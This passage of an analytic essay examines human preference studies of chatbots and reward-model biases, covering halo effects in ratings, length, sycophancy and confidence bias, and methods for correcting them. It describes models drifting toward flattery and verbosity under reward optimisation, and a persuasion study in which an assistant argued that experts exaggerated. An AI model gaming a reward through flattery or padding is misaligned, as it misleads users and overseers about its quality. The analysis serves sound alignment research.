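| Communication style and presentation | language, tone, personality, level of detail |
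| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | conversation flow, response to follow-up questions |
| Trust, ethics and safety | reliability, transparency, ethical conduct |

No question is about friendliness or care alone, so HUMAINE can't produce a warmth factor.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE's design and first results, from 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom who compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, and the paper appeared at ICLR. The newer findings come from *The State of HUMAINE*, a report that Prolific published itself in June 2026, covering 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people on 51 models.

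### From 30 ratings to four dimensions

The four dimensions came from a pilot study that was closer to a standard factor analysis than HUMAINE itself. 514 people chosen to represent the US population each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or finding gift ideas, using a different model for each. After each task, they rated the experience on 30 scales, including effectiveness, tone, transparency and cultural awareness.

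Four factors had eigenvalues above 1. Petrova and colleagues tried three-, four- and five-factor solutions. With three or five factors, some scales had communalities above 1, which would mean the factors explained more than all of a scale's variance. They also tested a theory with five dimensions, and the factors for task effectiveness and reasoning correlated at 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so this estimate suggests that the model had split one dimension into two.

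The researchers chose the final four dimensions partly by judgement. Adaptiveness overlapped heavily with effectiveness and reasoning in the pilot, but they kept it in a separate dimension to balance statistical support with useful distinctions.

As further support, they report values of Cronbach's alpha from 0.89 to 0.97. Alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula with scales in place of raters. The value of 0.969 for the eight task scales implies an average correlation of about 0.80 between them. The average is also about 0.80 for fluidity, and about 0.6 for communication and for trust. These figures show that the scales within each dimension correlate, but not that the dimensions are distinct, because every group would also have a high alpha if the ratings on all 30 scales reflected a single general impression.

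Each conversation had one rater, so a person who gave high marks to everything would have strengthened all the correlations. The pilot also provides little evidence about warmth, because its only scale covering empathy also covered honesty and fairness.

### One factor behind five answers

In the main study, Prolific found that a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variance in the five answers. If the questions were unrelated, it would explain 20 per cent. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + 4r) / 5 of the variance, so 65 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

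Prolific attributes the dominant factor to a halo effect, in which people form an overall preference for one model and answer all five questions based on it. This is plausible because the same person answers all five questions in one sitting, and nobody else rates that conversation, so averaging across raters cannot weaken an individual's halo effect. A general tendency to rate generously is not a good explanation, because it cancels out when a person compares two models.

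The last question would strengthen the first factor even without a halo. If the four dimensions were unrelated and people weighed them equally to choose the overall winner, that choice would correlate at 0.5 with each dimension. The first component would then explain 40 per cent of the variance, instead of the 20 per cent expected from five unrelated questions. According to Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier description of the study, participants are meant to consider all the factors when choosing the overall winner. Running the analysis on the four dimensions alone would remove the problem.

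Real differences between responses could also make raters' answers to the five questions correlate. A model that misunderstands a request will probably do the task badly, interrupt the flow of the conversation and seem less reliable. The study reduces such differences somewhat by pairing models of similar strength, but one model can still respond well and the other badly to the same request.

Speed is another possibility, since responses appear on the screen as the models produce them. One participant praised a model for being faster and having more relevant content, and another complained about text arriving one word at a time. A model could lose on several questions simply because it is slow.

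Researchers could separate a halo from real differences by showing the finished conversations to new people and asking each person only one of the five questions. Koch and colleagues did the equivalent with photographs. Only Prolific could run this test, because it does not release the conversations. The votes are easier to get, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), for example, uses them to compare the preferences of ethnic and political groups.

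The model rankings give some evidence of more than one dimension. In the original study, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for both communication and fluidity, while Magistral Medium ranked second for fluidity and twelfth for trust. But many models in the middle of the table were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Ties and stable loadings

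Participants in the original study called a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, but in only 10 per cent on the overall winner. This limits how strongly the two answers can correlate. With answers scored as −1, 0 or 1, the correlation would be at most 0.62 (the square root of 0.35 / 0.90) even if trust never contradicted the overall choice. Trust can therefore look like a separate dimension just because people rarely pick a winner on it.

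Perhaps they seldom do so because a request for a recipe gives them no reason to think about ethics. The same pattern appears in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual collection of 2,205 response comparisons. Annotators called a tie on safety in 94.6 per cent of cases and on truthfulness in 72.4 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent on overall quality. The rate for truthfulness ranged from 28.0 per cent in Yoruba to 98.8 per cent in Spanish, so ties must depend on the prompts or the annotators' habits as well as on the question.

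Prolific reports that the factor loadings differed by less than 0.04 between British and American participants, between people aged 18 to 34 and those over 55, and between ethnic groups. It concludes that the groups do not use the questions differently.

Similar loadings are not enough for that conclusion, because groups whose answers go together in the same way can still differ in how readily they pick a winner. In the original study, ties on task performance rose from 32 per cent among the youngest participants to 39 per cent among the oldest. Similar loadings also do not help to identify the factor, since either a halo effect or a real difference in quality could be equally common in every group.

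### Sweeps, focused choices and flips

Prolific also compared the four dimension answers with the overall choice in 48,864 decisive votes and sorted the votes into three groups.

| Family | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | no dimension contradicts the overall choice, and at most one is a tie |
| Focus | about 41% | some dimensions support the choice, and the rest are ties |
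| Flip | about 17% | at least one dimension favours the other model |

The low share of flips is consistent with a dominant factor. If people had answered the four questions at random, with tie rates like those in the original study, about 80 per cent of decisive votes would have contained a contradiction.

The focus votes are harder to interpret. A strong halo effect should lead people to favour their preferred model on every question, but in these votes they left two or more dimensions tied. They may have judged each dimension separately, or they may have had one mild preference that was strong enough to decide some questions but not others.

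The pattern of ties could help to decide between these explanations. If each person had only one preference, anyone who saw no difference in communication, where ties are rare, should also see none in trust, where ties are more common. Many votes with a tie on communication and a winner on trust would be evidence for separate judgements, although careless answers would also produce some.

Participants tended to repeat their judgement style. Among the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, the same detailed pattern recurred 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Prolific takes this as a sign that judgement style is partly a personal trait. It could also reflect how people fill in forms, because someone who clicks the same model five times to finish quickly gives the same answers as someone who thinks that model is better at everything.

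Strength of preference may also matter. People rated how likely they were to use the winner again on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.52 after a sweep, 4.40 after a focus vote and 4.27 after a flip. This is consistent with a clear preference spreading to more of the answers, but people would also be more satisfied with a model that really was better in every way.

Age, country, education and ethnicity had almost no relation to the styles. Prolific reports that the finer patterns within the three families are clear-cut and stable when it repeats the clustering. Distinct clusters are unsurprising, because each of the four questions can relate to the overall choice in only three ways, which gives 81 possible combinations. The clusters describe recurring combinations of answers, and showing that they are distinct ways of thinking would require evidence from outside the questionnaire.

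### Why 65 per cent does not explain 66 per cent

Prolific's programs could predict the overall winner from a conversation about 66 per cent of the time. The company suggests that this limit is probably related to the single factor that explains 65 per cent of the variance in the ratings. In its view, a program can at best recover the one judgement behind the answers.

But the two percentages measure different things. If participants picked one of the two models at random and then favoured it on all five questions, one factor would explain 100 per cent of the variance, and no program could predict the winner more than half the time.

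An idealised model shows how far apart the two figures are. Let a person's strength of preference for model A over model B follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and let a program's prediction of it do the same. If the two correlate at ρ, the program picks the right winner with probability

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

A program that recovered 65 per cent of the variance in preference would have a ρ of √0.65, or 0.81, and an accuracy of about 80 per cent. An accuracy of 66 per cent corresponds to a ρ of only 0.48, or about 23 per cent of the variance.

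The 65 per cent is also an average over five answers, while the program has to predict only one, the overall winner. The factor may be more closely related to that answer than to the other four, which would raise the limit further.

Studies without these five questions have reached similar accuracy. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a model ordered 65.8 per cent of PRISM pairs correctly, although PRISM recorded just one score for each response at that stage. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) correctly classified 64.2 per cent of the votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two chatbots. They fitted their model to the same votes, so its accuracy on new votes would probably be a little lower. HUMAINE's factor structure is therefore not needed to explain an accuracy in the mid-60s.

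Prolific tried several ways to improve accuracy. Having a language model read both conversations and pick a winner raised accuracy by about one point. Prolific also showed a language model which side had won and had it explain why, then turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response commits to a recommendation. A model scored the conversations again on these features without being told the winner. Adding the new scores lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

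That failure is relevant to the reasons Vodrahalli and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o for Chatbot Arena votes, because GPT-4o had also been told which responses won. An explanation can sound convincing to readers without helping to predict a choice.

The votes that Prolific can't predict may reflect preferences its measures don't capture, or people may vote inconsistently. The company plans to test this by having the same people judge the same comparisons twice.

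### Pooled and within-model effects

Prolific used language models to score the conversations on 14 features. The table shows how three of these features relate to winning, based on 49,383 votes. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that a lead of one standard deviation on the feature multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.28. The last column gives that model's chance of winning if the two models are otherwise evenly matched.

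| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning, within model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures ignore which models took part. For the within-model figures, Prolific added each model's general strength to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ(f_A − f_B)

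Here θ is a model's strength, f is its score on the feature in that conversation, and γ is the logarithm of the within-model odds ratio. Without the θ terms, the feature's estimated effect would include the effects of everything else that models scoring high on it do well. Models that achieve more of their users' goals may also be faster or more pleasant to talk to. Once θ accounts for such advantages, the odds ratio for substance falls from 1.49 to 1.28.

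The fall for sycophancy is larger, at about 60 per cent of the pooled effect on the logarithmic scale. Prolific attributes this to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But if the more sycophantic of two models were weaker in other respects, it would win less often, and the pooled odds ratio would be below 1.12. The pooled figure is higher, so the more sycophantic models must tend to be the stronger ones, at least in these votes. This is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the best models avoid sycophancy. A list of each model's average sycophancy and strength could show the source of the discrepancy.

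Prolific also calls the part that the adjustment removes an artefact, which may go too far. If people like a model more because its developer trained it to flatter them, that effect is real, and the adjustment removes it too.

The associations between style and votes on Compar:IA shrink in the same way. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 29.1 per cent higher odds of winning before they controlled for the model, and 11.0 per cent after. For average sentence length, the figure fell from 23.7 to 2.3 per cent.

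The HUMAINE scores have their own weakness, because a language model judged the features. In the original study, the judge gave 92.6 per cent of conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for achieving the user's goal, so these scores do little to distinguish one conversation from another. A judge may also favour the same styles that people do, and score an appealing response as more effective. That would overstate the importance of substance and understate the importance of style.

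The feature closest to warmth is what Prolific calls genuine engagement, which it distinguishes from being agreeable. Its within-model odds ratio was 1.31, slightly higher than that of substance, and 1.23 after controlling for substance. The judge was therefore picking up more than whether the response achieved the user's goal.

### Two different results for length

Prolific concludes from the verbosity figures that length doesn't help a response win votes, but in PRISM, length had the largest coefficient of any feature. Several differences between the studies could explain this, and other datasets help narrow them down.

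| Data | What people judged | Answer | Measure of length | Relation to the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, first turn | single responses | score | word count | positive |
| Compar:IA | mostly single responses | choice | token count | positive |
| HUMAINE | conversations | choice | verbosity scored by a language model | slightly negative |

The difference between scores and choices is probably not the main reason. Compar:IA voters also make choices, and a response's odds of winning were 8.3 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation of length, after controlling for the model, formatting and vocabulary. One of the vocabulary measures falls automatically as a text gets longer, so controlling for it may have removed some of the effect of length.

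Judging whole conversations could weaken the preference for length, because long responses become tiring after several turns. On Compar:IA, greater length was associated with 10.9 per cent higher odds of being preferred after a single turn and 7.7 per cent higher odds after several, but the difference was not statistically significant. Voters also chose whether to continue, so the single-turn and multi-turn conversations may have differed in other ways.

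In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings and invited 530 of the original participants back to talk to it. People preferred the fine-tuned versions to the standard one, even after conversations of several turns. The fine-tuned versions were more verbose, but they were also more sycophantic and more likely to build a relationship with the user, so the preference can't be attributed to length. The result still shows that people don't always come to dislike wordier models over a conversation.

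The age of the models is a better explanation. PRISM's 2023 models wrote responses with a median length of 57 words, and a response that short often omits something useful. The median on Compar:IA was 691 tokens, or several hundred words. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the answers at the median, greater length was associated with 44.6 per cent higher odds among the shorter answers but only 6.3 per cent among the longer ones. Most HUMAINE models are from 2025 and 2026 and presumably write long responses, so a small effect of length would not conflict with PRISM.

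Newer studies can still find a clear effect of length when people rate single responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 people rated responses that they either read or heard. Longer responses got higher ratings in both cases, with coefficients of 4.92 for text and 3.52 for audio. Listeners can't see lists or headings, so how a long text looks can't fully explain the effect.

How Prolific measured verbosity may matter most. Prolific reports that only about 15 per cent of winners were the wordier side. Two conversations almost never have the same number of words, so if this figure came from a word count and length made no difference, it would be about half. The judge must therefore have given both sides the same verbosity score in most pairs, probably around two thirds.

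The scores also had almost no correlation with substance (−0.02), although longer responses can usually cover more of what the user asked for. The judge may have marked a response as verbose only when it seemed padded. If so, HUMAINE shows that padding doesn't win votes, but people may still prefer longer responses that contain more. Prolific makes a similar distinction, saying that when a response is long because it is complete, it wins because of its completeness.

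But a judge's verbosity scores can also follow length closely, as they did in Contreras's study. Those scores were averages for each model, though, which are much less noisy than scores for single conversations.

Prolific could resolve most of this by repeating its within-model analysis with each conversation's word count as a predictor, both with and without a control for substance. If length had a positive effect that disappeared with the control, the extra words would matter mainly for their content, at least as far as the judge can measure it.

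## What reward models learn about length and style

People gave longer responses higher scores in PRISM, while Prolific found almost no advantage for verbosity in HUMAINE. A reward model trained on such judgements learns whatever helps to predict them, which can include a preference for length. Developers then use the reward model to train a language model, which can make its responses much longer even if the preference was too weak to notice in people's choices.

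### A length term in the choice formula

Let q be the quality of a response, L its length in hundreds of words, and β the extra reward that people give for each hundred words. The Bradley–Terry probability that people choose response A over response B becomes

P(A > B) = σ(Δq + βΔL)

Here Δq and ΔL are A's lead over B in quality and length, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Suppose A is one point worse than B but 300 words longer, and β is 0.5. The sum in the brackets is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so people choose A 62 per cent of the time. If length had no effect, they would choose it 27 per cent of the time. The reward model learns only from the texts and the choices, and it fits the choices best by scoring A half a point above B. More data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

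If the extra words contain useful advice, their value belongs in Δq. But choices alone can't determine how to divide the total between the two terms, just as partialling out length couldn't for ratings.

Even a small β can matter once developers optimise against the reward. In reinforcement learning, they train a language model to produce responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If k is the weight of that penalty, the best solution is

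new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/k)

where r is the reward. Take a β of 0.1. Given two equally good responses, people would choose one that is 100 words longer 52.5 per cent of the time, and it would take about 1,500 such choices to tell this from a coin toss. But with k at 0.1, training makes a response 2.7 times as likely for every extra 100 words, and 20 times as likely for an extra 300. If the starting model's response lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words and have no relation to quality, the average response becomes 100 words longer. Halving k doubles the increase.

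### What researchers knew by 2024

In 2023, Singhal et al. found that length biases in reward models strongly affected the results of training, often more than features unrelated to length, according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) proposed splitting the reward between two models, one for what people value and one that captures the length bias. ODIN (2024) gave a single reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, so that developers could train with the quality output alone.

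In August 2024, Chatbot Arena addressed the same problem in its rankings by introducing style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. The rankings then estimate how often a chatbot would win if both responses had the same style.

### Adding one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models and people react to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. They isolated each feature in four steps:

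1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. A language model rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by using more jargon.
3. It rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.
4. Reward models and people compare the two rewritten versions.

The comparison is between two rewritten versions of the answer, without the original. Rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, and using two rewrites helps cancel out those changes.

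For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three chat models acting as judges.

The reward models favoured the version with lists 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. People mostly shared the preference for lists, since the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The chat models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about 50 per cent of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a reward model.

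Across all the features, models and people disagreed on 39.4 per cent of pairs, but a panel of three people is a noisy measure of what the public prefers. If 60 per cent of the public would prefer one version, a panel of three picks the other 35 per cent of the time, so a model that always matched the public majority would still disagree with the panel that often. Participants could also call a tie, which the researchers counted as not favouring the altered version. Both problems make the disagreement look larger, though probably not by enough to explain the chat models' preference for flattery.

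The test of length varied other things too. In the researchers' example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise has more technical wording and new details, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day, so someone who disliked it might have been reacting to the jargon.

The reward models' preferences came partly from their training data. When only one of two responses contained a list, people had chosen that response 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it just 54.4 per cent of the time, yet the reward models strongly favoured jargon. Training on many weak signals could amplify a preference in this way.

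Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Most of the drop came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), while disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Before this training, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so training them to avoid both moved them further from people's choices.

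### Subtracting a fixed amount per word

The simplest correction for length is a penalty:

corrected reward = r − λL

In the worked example, a λ of 0.5 cancels β exactly, and the shorter, better response regains its one-point lead. But developers don't know β. If they set λ to 1 and the longer response is better by one point, its corrected lead is 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the worse response scores higher.

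Some developers instead include the length term when they train the reward model, and its sign then matters. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a multiple of the length difference from the reward difference in the loss, and subtracts it again when the model is used. If the reward model is flexible enough, the two steps cancel, because training raises the rewards of longer responses by exactly the amount that the second step removes. Adding the term during training and leaving it out afterwards would remove the bias, because the term would account for the effect of length and the reward would reflect only quality.

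Zhang and colleagues also balance the training data, a method that doesn't have this problem. They sample pairs so that the longer and shorter responses win closer to equally often. But if people chose the longer responses for their content, balancing also hides some of that preference.

### Fitting a curve to the bias

A fixed penalty per word assumes that the bias grows in a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimate its shape from the reward model itself:

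1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up the length bias.
2. They train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from nothing but the length of each response. Its predictions trace the curve that relates length to reward.
3. They continue training the reward model with two goals, which are to predict people's choices and to bring the correlation between its scores and the network's predictions to zero. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the network, so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores.

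The fitted reward curve rose almost linearly with response length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suits short responses would therefore penalize long ones too much. Length also affected votes on Compar:IA far more among shorter answers, so the curve may partly reflect what people prefer.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices when they chose the longer response and when they chose the shorter one. The researchers built each version on both of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B.

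| Correction | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Without a correction, the Gemma version did slightly worse than chance when people had chosen the shorter response. The fitted curve nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between these cases and those where people had chosen the longer response. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent for Qwen and rising from 66.4 to 67.3 per cent for Gemma.

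Language models trained with the corrected rewards also wrote shorter responses. The Qwen model's responses averaged 757 characters, compared with 1,089 with the uncorrected reward model. After an adjustment for length, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the starting model's 62.2 per cent of the time, up from 58.6 per cent.

The correction lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points on pairs where people had chosen the longer response. Zhao and colleagues argue that the reward model had only lost a shortcut, because ranking by length alone would get all of these pairs right. That is probably true of some pairs, but where people chose the longer response for its extra detail, the correction removes something they wanted. The researchers themselves question whether human preferences are independent of length.

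### Scores with the same spread at every length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* starts from a definition of what an unbiased reward model should do. Its score for a response should stay the same if the response had been a different length and nothing else about it had changed. Nobody can observe that second response, so Wang and colleagues enforce a condition that follows from the definition under their assumptions, which is that scores and length should be statistically independent. The method, called causal regularisation, has three steps:

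1. Sort the responses into groups by length.
2. For each pair of groups, measure how far apart their distributions of scores are, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares whole distributions and can therefore detect curved relationships too.
3. Add these distances, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual training loss.

In another version, which they call conditional, the researchers apply the penalty to chosen and rejected responses separately.

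On a dataset of general instructions, both versions gave a better balance of win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The researchers also tested sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right" mostly to the preferred responses in the training data. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6 per cent with the basic version and 19.8 per cent with the conditional version.

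The conditional version could reduce accuracy, however. When the models had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, its average accuracy was about 59 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 88 per cent for the basic version. On restaurant reviews, both the conditional and basic versions improved accuracy.

Independence is also the wrong target when length and quality have a common cause. If models happen to do well on questions that call for long answers, a fair score would still correlate with length. The preference loss also ignores any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. Training could therefore make scores independent of length across the dataset by lowering every score on prompts with long responses, while longer responses to the same prompt still scored higher. Wang and colleagues' training probably did more than this, because when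 they ranked 50 responses to each prompt, reward models trained with a larger penalty put shorter responses nearer the top.

None of these three corrections adapts to how much length a request calls for. In PRISM, people rewarded length more in conversations about controversial topics, and a correction that suits a quick factual question would be too strong for a request for a detailed report. Bu et al. (2025) therefore added a component that analyses the prompt and reweights the reward to suit it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists that paper among five for which the true quality of responses fell in at least one setting, according to either the papers themselves or its own re-tests.

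### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for a single feature can fail without the usual tests detecting it. Features such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with one another, and a reward model may favour several of them. Removing the reward for length leaves the rewards for the others in place, and training can then optimise more strongly for those features.

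A small example shows how this works. Suppose that

reward = quality + 0.2 × length + 0.2 × confidence

with length and confidence in standard deviations, normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Keep k at 0.1. The table shows how far training moves the average response, in standard deviations, before and after a correction that removes the length term.

| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting model | Before: length | Before: confidence | After: length | After: confidence |
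|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +3 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

If shorter responses tend to be more confident, the correction for length doubles the rise in confidence, because the reward for length had been limiting it. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence rises by the same amount as before the correction. If longer responses tend to be more confident, it rises less.

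The reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any test that scores a fixed set of responses, as RewardBench does, would give the same result for all three, even though the trained models behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They hold the reward model, the correction and the test responses fixed, change only the starting model, and get four different outcomes, from a clean success to a fall in true quality. Knowing the exact quality of every test response would not be enough to distinguish the four.

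They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with length penalties of three strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
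| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same after training without a penalty, so the penalty must have caused the damage to both.

It is less certain that a reward for confidence was the reason. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident wording higher. But a model that has to write briefly may drop both its hedges and the reasoning that helps it answer correctly, even if the reward model does not score confident wording higher. Telling the untrained model to write responses of about 170 tokens would help to separate the two explanations. If its confidence rose and its accuracy fell as much as they did with training, brevity alone would be enough to explain the changes.

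They also re-tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to length after training. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled, but pooling hid two errors. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was larger than their length bias before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five reward models tested ended up favouring longer responses.

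Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to rule out such failures. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select or train responses from at least two starting models, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. They include sycophancy partly because it is related to length. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Shortening responses could therefore also make them more flattering, although it didn't in the experiment.

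Warmth is not on the list, but it could change too, because a length penalty gives a model a reason to leave out reassurance.

### Friendly responses and human-like ones

People seem to reward warmth in some kinds of conversation but not others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed 5,240 choices from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of 29 properties of each response, such as "friendly" and "clear", and the researchers measured length by counting words. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each property helped a response to win when the others were equal. In small talk and discussions of values, length helped most and friendliness came second. When GPT-4-Turbo acted as the judge, the absence of severe errors helped most, and neither length nor friendliness was among the top three.

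Friendliness therefore had an effect beyond length in these conversations, but the control for length was weak. The regression included only which response was longer, not by how much. If friendlier responses tended to be much longer, the estimated effect of friendliness would include some of the effect of the extra words.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HUMT DUMT* that people preferred responses that sounded less human. They measured human-like tone by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more likely the first 300 characters of a response are after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. Across five preference datasets, the chosen responses were 1 to 4 per cent less human-like by this measure than the rejected ones, with the largest difference in PRISM. For greetings, the preferred responses were about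 3 per cent more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers measured warmth in the same way, comparing phrases such as "The friend said" with phrases such as "The enemy said". Warmth correlated with human-like tone at 0.45, so the two share about 20 per cent of their variance, and a preference for less human-like responses is not the same as a preference for cold ones. Some of the overlap may come from using GPT-2 for both measures. In PRISM, the preferred responses scored only about 1 per cent lower on warmth, but 6 per cent lower on social closeness. Kyrychenko and colleagues, using a different tool on the same dataset, found a small positive association between compassion and people's scores.

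Length could account for some of the apparent preference for less human-like responses. Longer texts scored lower on human-like tone in at least one of the two kinds of text the researchers analysed, model responses and web pages. People often choose the longer response, so they would tend to choose the less human-like one even if they didn't care about tone. Cheng and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt but did not adjust for length.

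They also trained a Llama model to sound less human and asked people to compare it with the original on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like version for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Some participants liked the original for being friendly and engaging, while others found it too friendly or disliked a machine saying it was sorry. Several praised the less human-like version for being less wordy.

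Tone can also distort the tests that developers use to compare reward models. In one set of mathematics problems in RewardBench, the word "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a reward model could do well on that set just by penalising that word. In RewardBench's chat portion, the better responses are more human-like.

### Do reward scores track warmth?

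A reward model's scores may depend on more than the human choices these studies examine. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models rank words related to different values. Reward models built on Llama favoured words for agency (competence), and those built on Gemma favoured words for communion (warmth). The underlying language models had the same leanings before they were trained on preferences. Two developers could therefore use the same human choices and get reward models that score warmth differently. However, a model that gives a high score to a word about affection won't necessarily give one to a caring response.

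A more direct test would compare reward scores with people's separate ratings of the same responses. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) relates three reward models' scores to human ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the four qualities that experts rated in SummEval, but it does not include warmth. Once people have rated a set of responses for warmth and competence, scoring them with several reward models takes little compute. Researchers could then check whether each model's scores rise with rated warmth among responses to the same prompt, and how much of that relationship remains among responses of similar length.

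## Experiments that change tone and check for length

Ratings of existing responses don't show whether a warm response scored well because it was warm, because it was longer or because a better model wrote it. To narrow this down, researchers can prepare a warm and a neutral version of the same response and randomly assign each reader to one of them. Differences between readers then cancel out on average, so a reliable difference in their reactions must come from the text. But changing the tone of a text usually changes something else about it too.

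### What a change of tone should leave alone

Suppose people rate the warm version T points higher than the neutral one on "caring". If the effects simply add up,

T = d + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Here d is the effect of the tone itself. Each a is how much the rewriting changed another feature, such as length, and the corresponding b is that feature's effect on the rating. If the warm version is 30 words longer, every ten words add 0.1 points, and the total effect T is 0.8 points, then length accounts for 0.3 points and tone for 0.5, provided nothing else changed. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of T but not of d.

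Researchers rarely know b, but they don't need it when a is zero, so keeping a feature the same in both versions is safer than adjusting for it afterwards. For warmth, the features to hold fixed include the advice, factual accuracy, length, formatting, reading difficulty and confidence of the wording. Some of these are hard to separate from warmth even in principle. For example, short, plain sentences may help make a response sound friendly, so making both versions equally hard to read could remove some of the warmth.

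### Greetings, praise and emojis

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth together with personal context. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning to build a flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended a budget for the project's risks, then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. The counterarguments were opinions about a fictional project, so a warmer tone could not make them less accurate.

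The warm assistant opened with a greeting like "Great question" and added emojis. The personal one explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion by the drop. Reading ease is the Flesch score, on which higher numbers mean easier text.

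| Assistant | Words per answer | Reading ease | Rated warmth (1–7) | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
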